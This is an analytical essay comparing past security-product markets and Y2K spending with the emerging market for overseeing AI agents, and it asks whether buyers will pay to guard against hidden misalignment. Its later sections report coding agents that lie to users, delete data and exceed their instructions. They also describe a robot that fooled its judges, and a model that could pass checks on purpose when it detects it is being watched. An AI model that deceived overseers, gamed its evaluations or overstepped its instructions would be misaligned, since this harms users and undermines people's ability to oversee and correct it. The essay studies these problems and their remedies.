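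Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* argues that agents are repeating the older history on a "compressed timeline". Its best evidence is that attacks work in similar ways. Early Intel processors let any program overwrite any part of memory, and language models likewise have no built-in barrier between instructions and the text they read. The article also says that agents already have most of what the Morris worm needed, but too few are connected to one another. These similarities are a good reason to expect familiar attacks, but the article gives no dates to show that the response is coming faster.

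AI security products may still have arrived quickly because an established industry was ready to sell them. Hardly anyone sold security software in 1976, but by 2023 large security firms had sales staff, money to buy start-ups, and customers with budgets. That would shorten the wait for products, though not necessarily for effective ones.

### Whether an incident comes first

The cases sort roughly by what came first:

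- The product: antivirus software, website certificates, cyber insurance, cloud security and the first AI security products.
- The incident: public certificate logs and, less clearly, firewalls and EDR.
- A rule: card security assessments, and much of the demand for mainframe access control.

Firewalls are a doubtful case because some organisations were using routers as firewalls about a year before the Morris worm. EDR tools were on sale soon after Google disclosed its break-in, but their strongest growth came years later, with ransomware. The first mainframe product slightly predates the 1977 law that Schrager credits with most of its later sales.

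In most of these cases, someone built the product before a disaster. There is more support for the idea that incidents persuade people to buy. The Michelangelo virus and ransomware both led people to buy a great deal of software, but spending on cloud security showed no obvious jump after the Capital One breach.

Small incidents may matter more than famous ones. The University of Illinois at Chicago wrote its first access controls because students were overwriting other people's files, a problem that never made the news. The historian Jeffrey Yost studied the industry's first decade through interviews and archives, and concludes in *Access Control Software, Corporate Responsibility, and the Origin and Early History* that many early customers took meaningful security measures only as a "responsive last resort". A list of famous attacks would miss most of what those customers were responding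 to.

A trigger is also easy to find in hindsight. Suppose serious attacks make the news once a year on average, at random times. The chance that at least one happened in the two years before any given date is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. Most product launches would therefore come within two years after an attack, even if no attack had prompted them.

### Buying, bundling and staying independent

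Large firms have absorbed most of the companies in these cases. A larger software or security firm can buy the specialist, or the platform's owner can include the protection in the platform, so that few customers buy it separately. Some specialists, though, grow large enough to stay independent.

| Case | Purchases by larger firms | Bundling by the platform | Independent leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
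| Mainframe access control | ACF2 and Top Secret | IBM offered RACF free | None |
| Antivirus software | Most early rivals | Windows includes a scanner | Gen Digital, for consumers |
| Firewalls | Several, by Cisco and Juniper | Limited | Check Point, Palo Alto Networks |
| Website certificates | VeriSign's and Symantec's businesses | Cloud hosts include basic certificates | DigiCert, Sectigo |
| EDR | Most early sellers | Microsoft includes it in costly licences | CrowdStrike |
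| Cloud security | Dome9, Evident.io and RedLock; later Wiz | Basic checks only | None as large as Wiz was |

Every row includes an acquisition. The time from the first product to the first notable acquisition was about five years for mainframe access control, three for antivirus software, four for firewalls, two for EDR and eight for cloud security. These intervals didn't shorten steadily either.

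Through acquisitions alone, Broadcom now owns leading products from three different periods of computer security. It acquired both ACF2 and Top Secret when it bought Computer Associates, by then called CA, in 2018. It later added Symantec's business products and Carbon Black.

Bundling hurt specialists most when the protection was simple and customers used a single platform. Home users needed one scanner for one Windows computer, and most small websites needed only a basic certificate. IBM's mainframe customers also had one platform, and most eventually used RACF. Companies that use several clouds, or a mix of Windows and other machines, have more reason to pay for a product that covers them all. This explanation fits the six cases, but they cannot confirm it because it comes from them.

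Google's purchase of Wiz combines two of these outcomes. Google, a platform owner, bought the leading specialist but still sells Wiz to customers of competing clouds. The purchase would become bundling only if Google included most of Wiz in its ordinary cloud service.

A specialist start-up that stays independent can also grow large enough to buy newer ones. Check Point and Palo Alto Networks grew by selling firewalls, then bought cloud and AI start-ups. CrowdStrike has also bought AI start-ups.

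### The year 2000 problem

In the late 1990s, companies spent heavily on a computer problem before it had caused any large failure. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 98 in 1998 and get 33. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Nobody knew how many programs would fail, or how many of the chips in lifts, medical equipment and power stations would.

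The Commerce Department report *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) estimated that American businesses and government would spend about $100 billion on Y2K, or $365 per resident. Spending peaked at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The White House estimated the federal government's share at $8.34 billion (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). John Koskinen, the president's adviser on the problem, put spending in the rest of the world at another $100 billion (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). Other estimates of the world total went as high as $500 billion. All these figures are rough, because many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code.

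Companies were slow to act on warnings about the problem. The programmer Bob Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, but the subject got little attention until the mid-1990s, according to Mulvin (2020), in *Distributing liability*. In 1986 Ross Anderson worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software, and his manager pointed out that it would start to break in 1999. The directors had already approved the plan and would not tolerate opposition. The manager resigned, and the bank later spent heavily on repairs (Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*).

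A fixed deadline eventually made delay harder. In 1986 the bank's directors could leave the problem to their successors, but by 1997 most managers expected to still be in their jobs in 2000. They also saw small failures early, because some programs handled future dates. In 1997 a Michigan supermarket sued the maker of its cash registers, which could stop working for up to five hours after reading a credit card that expired after 1999. The two companies that had supplied and installed the registers settled for $250,000. By mid-1998, 44 per cent of companies in an industry survey had already experienced some disruption.

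Disclosure rules made inaction visible to investors. In early 1997, only 10 per cent of American listed companies' annual reports contained the phrase "Year 2000". That rose to 70 per cent after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) twice told companies what to disclose. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) then set a stricter test. A company had to report if it had not finished assessing the problem, or if the consequences would be serious without repairs, even if it expected its repairs to work. Companies also had to describe their readiness, costs, risks and backup plans. The approaching date would have increased disclosure anyway, and the SEC found many of the early reports too vague.

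Companies also feared lawsuits. A U.S. Senate report cited an estimate from Lloyd's of London that litigation in the United States could cost more than $1 trillion, and insurers tried to exclude such losses from their policies. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) explains how this affected managers. Anyone who recommended waiting and repairing whatever broke would get little credit for saving money, but a lot of blame if an important system failed. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, since a New Year without failures would look like success.

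In July 1999 Congress limited Y2K lawsuits through the Y2K Act, which gave companies 90 days to fix a fault before a case could proceed, capped some damages and generally made each company responsible only for its own share of the harm. By then companies had probably spent most of their money for Y2K repairs. IT World Canada reports that congressional investigators later found fewer than 100 lawsuits, 18 of which used the new law.

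The year 2000 problem was also an unusually easy risk to assess. A company knew when to expect failures, could trace them to a date and could check a repair by setting a test computer's clock forward. The company itself would suffer from its failures. The main exception was harm to others, such as a power company's customers, but regulators watched those industries closely.

### Whether the spending was necessary

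Hundreds of faults appeared in the new year, but there was no major disruption. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. Stephen Horn, who led a House subcommittee on the issue, argued that company boards would never have let managers waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). Horn's argument is weak because the incentives Quiggin describes would have led private companies to overspend as well.

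Peter Neumann of SRI, who had defended the Orange Book's design proofs, maintained that many critical systems would have failed without repairs. One failure in Britain, a date error at a Sheffield hospital, gave 154 pregnant women incorrect prenatal test results, and at least two terminations followed, according to Mulvin.

Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and many small businesses did nothing, but neither Italy nor these businesses suffered much. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and Quiggin argues that it should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

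The Senate committee answered that late starters had benefited from American tools and experience, and from multinational companies repairing their own systems abroad. Some countries had also set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. These are reasonable objections to using Italy as an example of what happens without repairs, but they do not show that every country needed to check as much as the United States did.

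Anderson's survey of Cambridge University, finished three weeks before the deadline, helps separate useful repairs from unnecessary ones. The university had more than 150 departments, colleges and other bodies, with equipment ranging from office computers to medical scanners. Staff found faults, but none that would have seriously disrupted the university if left until January. Anderson concluded that most of the preparation was wasted. However, manufacturers had already supplied repairs for the expensive equipment, so the university partly relied on others' work.

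Predictions of chip failures were far too high. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of chips to fail, but tests later that year suggested 0.001 per cent, or ten failures in a million chips instead of at least 20,000.

Large central systems probably needed repairs, and much of the checking of small devices and small businesses was probably unnecessary. Nobody has measured how much of the $100 billion went to each. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains that there has been almost no serious research on whether the spending was worthwhile.

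### How the choice of cases affects the answers

The year 2000 problem rarely appears in histories of the security industry, perhaps because it left no lasting category. Governments had planned for some of the work to continue for years, but ended it within months. This points to a wider problem with the comparison, because all nine cases in the first table became industries or are becoming ones, and that is largely why they have histories.

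Suppose 20 new dangers appeared and eight of them led to an industry. A history of only those eight would suggest that danger always produces an industry, when it did so 40 per cent of the time. Failed products also leave fewer records. The Orange Book's A1 systems are an exception, because the government paid for much of the work and several people involved later wrote about it.

The cases are not independent, because the same companies were often customers in several of them, and sellers reused old methods and compliance rules.

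Sellers and investors also wrote much of the history. Schrager is the main source for ACF2's sales, including the figure of 2,700 installations worldwide, and Workbench is the main source for the early cloud start-ups.

Sellers can also influence how dangerous a problem seems. Anderson describes how computer makers once sponsored research claiming that an average company could not survive long without its computers. The makers stood to sell each customer a second mainframe as a backup. Then, in the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in London's Bishopsgate destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but there were no reports of any firm going out of business.

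## Whether buyers will pay to oversee the risks that matter

Companies are already buying products to secure their AI agents and will probably buy more. These sales may do little to reduce the risk from a capable model that hides its aims, because a buyer is unlikely to notice such a model and might bear only a small part of the harm it caused. Some people who worry about this risk nevertheless want to sell products to guard against it.

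### The case for safety products

Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for doing so. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. By Hobbhahn's definition, an AGI safety product makes money and also makes AGI meaningfully safer. Improving it for customers should improve the safety of the most advanced models too. The case has four premises:

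1. Customers already meet mild forms of the dangerous failures.
2. Tools that catch the mild forms will also help with severe ones.
3. Demand for such tools will grow with AI's share of the economy.
4. Founders who care about extreme risks will build better tools than founders who only want profit.

The second premise matters most, because without it the revenue would fund work on the wrong problem. Hobbhahn thinks the case for it is clearest for software that monitors agents. Many companies will want to monitor their agents, and better monitoring methods should also work on new kinds of failure.

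Other supporters add that revenue redirects research that has stopped being useful. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay from April 2026, quotes BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot reasons that people who buy a product want it, and that those who don't buy it haven't heard of it, think it costs too much or have no use for it. The essay also quotes Dave Orr, who says that non-profits easily drift into work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing, because results are hard to measure and funders make decisions only once a year.

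### Failures that customers already see

The evidence for the first premise is good. Apollo Research (2026) reports that coding agents doing real work lie to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. Apollo also says on its product page that it has found more than 40 recurring kinds of failure in tens of thousands of records of agents' work. It gives no failure rate in either place, and it sells a remedy for these failures. But the Replit deletion and Gray Swan's cheating tests also support the premise.

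Customers mostly pay to avoid the damage, though, not the deception behind it. *Announcing Watcher Live* promises to prevent data leaks, deleted code repositories and outages, most of which a company would notice quickly. Apollo Research may well use its earnings to study why agents lie, but a competitor could win the same customers with software that blocks dangerous commands without checking why the agent tried them.

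### Whether the tools would work on worse failures

Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of today's models, with the same basic design and much more training on long tasks. Software for testing models would then need only modest changes. Future models may stop reasoning in words that people can read, but they will probably keep writing code and using other programs for longer, and a monitor can inspect those actions. Methods for common problems might also carry over to rare ones. For example, a vendor could adapt a monitor built to catch data leaks so that it looks for scheming. Anyone who thinks that AGI will have a very different design, or that its safety depends on a theoretical breakthrough, has little reason to accept this argument.

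Endpoint detection gives reason for caution about AI oversight, since nearly all the vendors in MITRE's tests missed a familiar attack technique when MITRE carried it out differently. Those vendors had years of real attacks to learn from, while AI oversight vendors have far fewer examples of models that hide their aims.

A misaligned model could also look like a well-behaved one. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. The robot had learned to do what its judges rewarded, without intending to deceive them. A more capable model that detected when people were watching could pass their checks on purpose, and its customers would think the product worked.

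Some protections work without detecting a model's misbehaviour. Hobbhahn points out that access controls meant to stop dishonest staff and outside attackers also restrict a misaligned model. The second premise is therefore most convincing for products that limit what agents can do, and least convincing for products that learn to recognise bad behaviour from past examples. Those limits must still hold against agents that are good at breaking into computers, as OpenAI's were.

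### How far demand would reach

Hobbhahn's comparison with IT security puts security at 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market, which looks somewhat high. In *Forecast*, Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025) expected customers to spend $244 billion on information security in 2026. Their employer, Gartner (2026), expects total IT spending of $6.37 trillion, which would make security's share just under 4 per cent.

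Spending on securing AI is much smaller. In August, Gartner (2026) put it at $2.8 billion for 2026 and $4.8 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is 4.4 per cent of the $64 billion that Gartner expects customers to spend on AI models and platforms, and 0.1 per cent of the $2.6 trillion it forecasts for AI of every kind, more than half of which is for infrastructure. The $2.6 trillion includes $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", which probably consists mostly of security products that use AI.

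These figures support the third premise so far, since spending on securing AI is growing by 83 per cent this year and all AI spending by 47 per cent. However, Gartner's four named segments are application security, control over how staff use AI, governance platforms, and gateways, and none is specifically for finding misaligned models. Almost half of the money falls under "other".

Demand for oversight could also stop growing once AI is reliable enough to use. Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year, one in 100 goes wrong, and each failure costs $500. Failures then cost $500,000 a year, so a $50,000 monitor that prevents half of them is worth buying. If better models cut the failure rate to one in 10,000, failures cost only $5,000 and the company cancels the monitor. But the company might instead increase its agents' work to 10 million tasks a year, which would bring the cost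 back to $500,000. Growing use can therefore sustain demand, but only for oversight of failures that the company can see and count.

According to a comment on *machines of faithful obedience*, many software companies once did just enough security work to avoid being obviously broken. Microsoft didn't make security its highest priority until Bill Gates's 2002 memo, which followed some huge scandals.

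The most capable models may have no outside customers, because developers can use them internally before release. The Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's own tests. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, the start-up founder Eric wrote in 2023 that leading developers wanted simulated attacks, evaluations and labelled data from outside firms. Eric thought the market was small, even if each developer might pay a lot. Developers can also build their own tools, and a vendor that depends on four or five customers has little power to make demands of them.

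### Two risks in the opposite order

Suppose that each year a company's agents have a 5 per cent chance of destroying a database, which would cost the company $2 million, and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost society $10 billion. The company is worth $500 million, so it cannot lose more than that.

| Risk | Expected yearly cost to society | Expected yearly cost to the company |
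|---|---|---|
| Destroyed database | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Disaster | $1 million | At most $50,000 |

The risk of disaster matters ten times as much to society as the risk to the database, but at most half as much to the company. The company would buy a $40,000 product that halved the risk to the database, because its expected losses would fall by $50,000. If a product at the same price halved the risk of disaster, society's expected losses would fall by $500,000, but the company wouldn't buy it because its own would fall by at most $25,000.

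A single $40,000 product that halved both risks would sell easily. The company would buy it to protect the database, and everyone else would get the larger benefit for free. The case for safety products depends on finding such products. But if the part that guards against disaster added more than $25,000 to the price, the company would do better to buy a competitor's product without it.

A company whose agents had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year would have one disaster in 10,000 years on average, so almost every such company would conclude from experience that its agents were safe. If 1,000 companies each ran this risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent.

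The order depends on the company's size. A company worth more than $1 billion could rank the disaster first, and the leading AI developers could pay the full $10 billion. They would still have too little reason to prevent the disaster if they expected nobody to trace it to them, or if the harm could be more than any company could pay for.

### Whether fixing small failures could make things worse

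A safety improvement can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for cases where a model is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to benefit.

Suppose a developer worth $500 million is considering a release that would earn it $100 million and bring its customers $100 million in benefits, but might cause the $10 billion disaster. The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, since a 20 per cent chance of losing $500 million offsets the $100 million it would earn. Society gains on average only if the chance is below 2 per cent, since a 2 per cent chance of losing $10 billion offsets the combined benefit of $200 million. Safety work that cut the chance from 30 to 10 per cent would therefore lead the developer to make the release, with an expected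 harm of $1 billion. Cutting the chance to 1 per cent would make the release worthwhile for both the developer and society.

Removing small failures can also remove warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was openly misaligned in 2023. Guest and colleagues think that Microsoft could have made the misalignment less blatant with existing training methods, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. Those methods might not work on more capable models, and the episode made many more people aware of the problem without causing much harm.

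*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* goes further and argues that work on well-understood problems may do more harm than good, because solving them brings forward the release of powerful AI and leaves less time for problems that leaders do not understand. By this reasoning, explaining an obscure problem to those leaders is almost as good as solving it.

This argument holds only if leaders wait for solutions. One commenter gave an example of leaders not waiting: the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another reply, which the article credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is that people sometimes have to solve the easier problem first. They may need to learn to align today's models before they can align more capable ones.

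The valley is a serious objection to some products but a weak one to others. Software that stops a bank's agents from leaking files probably has little effect on when a developer releases its next model. A tool that made the developer more confident in a dangerous model could have a large effect. Preventing damage can also still leave the public with a warning. If a monitor blocks a deletion and someone publishes the fact, the public learns more than it would if the deletion had happened and the company had kept it quiet. Guest and colleagues still expect public support for alignment work to be highly beneficial if institutions guard against these side effects.

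### Whether good intentions survive customers

The fourth premise is that founders who care about extreme risks will prepare for dangers their customers have not yet faced. In a comment on Eric's article, Hobbhahn also described how such founders could drift from that aim. An evaluator might set out to test the most advanced models, then find that only a few companies build them, while many others will pay for tests of ordinary systems. It could easily justify each step towards those customers as a way to fund its mission. By the time it had shifted, some of its investors and staff would have joined for the product rather than the mission.

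*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes a blunter version of the objection from the activist Kat Woods: "Your customers usually don't care about their purchases making the world better." The essay gives critics' main example as OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. The essay responds that Anthropic refused the US government's demand to remove safeguards, with a $200 million contract at stake. Two examples are too few to show how often companies drift away from safety.

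Revenue is also a less reliable guide than BlueDot suggests, because it shows that buyers want a product, not that the product works. Websites paid for TRUSTe's privacy seal, for example, although the seal was a poor guide to which sites were trustworthy. When customers can judge the result, a lack of revenue can usefully end research that nobody needs. But a researcher who followed revenue alone would probably give up on hidden misalignment, because no customer has complained of it.

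Profit-seeking companies will build many reliability tools without encouragement. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an article from the research organisation Apart, compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that much of the $67 billion already went on reliability, security and monitoring, and the author agreed. So founders who care about extreme risks will make the most difference by spending some of their income on protection that customers have not asked for.

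### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a market would supply. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms use it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
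3. Each firm decides how much to add to the provider's safety work.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. The provider bears none of this directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is:

cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

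Here *k* is the number of safety training examples the firm pays for, and *n* is the number the provider pays for. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples fit the firm's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, 1,600 of the provider's examples are worth 40 of the firm's own. The number *b* measures how much accidents cost a firm with little safety training, β measures how quickly training helps, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

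Each firm trains until another example would cost more than it saves. Suppose that point is 100 examples. If the provider's work is worth 40 examples, the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the firm cuts its own to 30 and the model is no safer. The provider can raise the total only by contributing more than 100. Higher fines also raise the total, but slowly. When β is 1, a fourfold increase in *b* doubles the amount of training and halves the chance of an accident.

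Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its work benefits every firm but it collects only part of that benefit in fees. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

New liability for the provider increases safety if most accident costs are avoidable. Otherwise, it can reduce safety by making the whole business less profitable. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

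Tsoy's model applies to accidents like the destroyed database, but it excludes catastrophic risks. It covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, and it assumes that firms know what accidents cost them. Neither assumption fits an AI that hides its aims, since more training might just teach it to hide them better. The main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to the firms' customers. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of safety spending could go up or down, because a safer AI is also cheaper to use and so gets used more.

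### What could close the gap

Each of these remedies has a precedent in the older markets.

| Remedy | What it could change | Past case |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company that takes the risk bears more of the harm | Chip cards, 2015 |
| Incident disclosure | Outsiders learn about failures | Breach notices, from 2003 |
| Required audits | Someone checks a company's claims | Card security assessments, from 2004 |
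| Public purchasing | Sellers gain a customer for extra protection | "C2 by '92" |
| Publicly funded tests | Buyers learn which products work | Orange Book evaluations |

Liability works well for harm that people can trace. Counterfeit card fraud fell sharply at merchants with chip readers after liability for it shifted in 2015. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* describes AI companies that also acted under legal pressure. Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and xAI restricted it after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI announced new safety features only after families sued over the suicides of young users.

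A company worth $500 million still could not pay for a $10 billion disaster. The law could require it to insure the full amount. The expected cost would be $1 million a year, and a premium based on that would give the company a strong reason to reduce the risk. But AIUC's policies cover only up to $50 million, and insurers excluded many of the largest losses after NotPetya. The government would probably have to provide most of the cover, and it would find the risk as hard to price as insurers do.

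Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft somewhat, especially where companies also had to notify a regulator. California requires AI developers to report critical incidents, and New York soon will. Extending these rules to serious actions that a monitor blocked would preserve some of the warnings that might otherwise be lost when safety products prevent incidents. Customers would not want their private projects made public, so vendors might have to limit their reports to the number and type of failures.

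An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence and the quality of the test. Heartland chose and paid the assessor that passed it while intruders were inside its network. Browser makers had more success overseeing certificate authorities because they were independent of them and could reject their certificates. Guest and colleagues suggest a similar power for AI regulators, who could refuse to license a release that posed more risk than society would accept. In the earlier example, the regulator would apply society's limit of 2 per cent instead of the developer's 20. It would first need to know whether the chance of disaster was 1 per cent or 10, which no existing test can reliably measure.

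Government purchasing can spread protections that are already practical. The "C2 by '92" policy helped make Orange Book ratings common for ordinary operating systems, but government demand never created much of a market for the slow and expensive A1 systems. Agencies could likewise refuse to buy agents that lack narrow permissions or a log they cannot edit. They would probably have less success persuading developers to build a model that was much safer but much less useful. A purchasing rule would also not cover the models that developers keep for themselves, unless the contract included them.

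Buyers have little reason to fund better tests for hidden misalignment, because their competitors would benefit just as much. Guest and colleagues argue that public money should fund work that reduces risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies already pay for usefulness. Public funding is not enough, since the Orange Book's free evaluations often came too late to be useful. MITRE's tests were voluntary, and several of the largest vendors left.

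A public tester of AI would therefore need enough staff to keep up with new models, and a legal right to test them even if their developers object. Current budgets are small for this work. The £11 million that Britain has promised for new assurance methods is well under 1 per cent of what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI this year.
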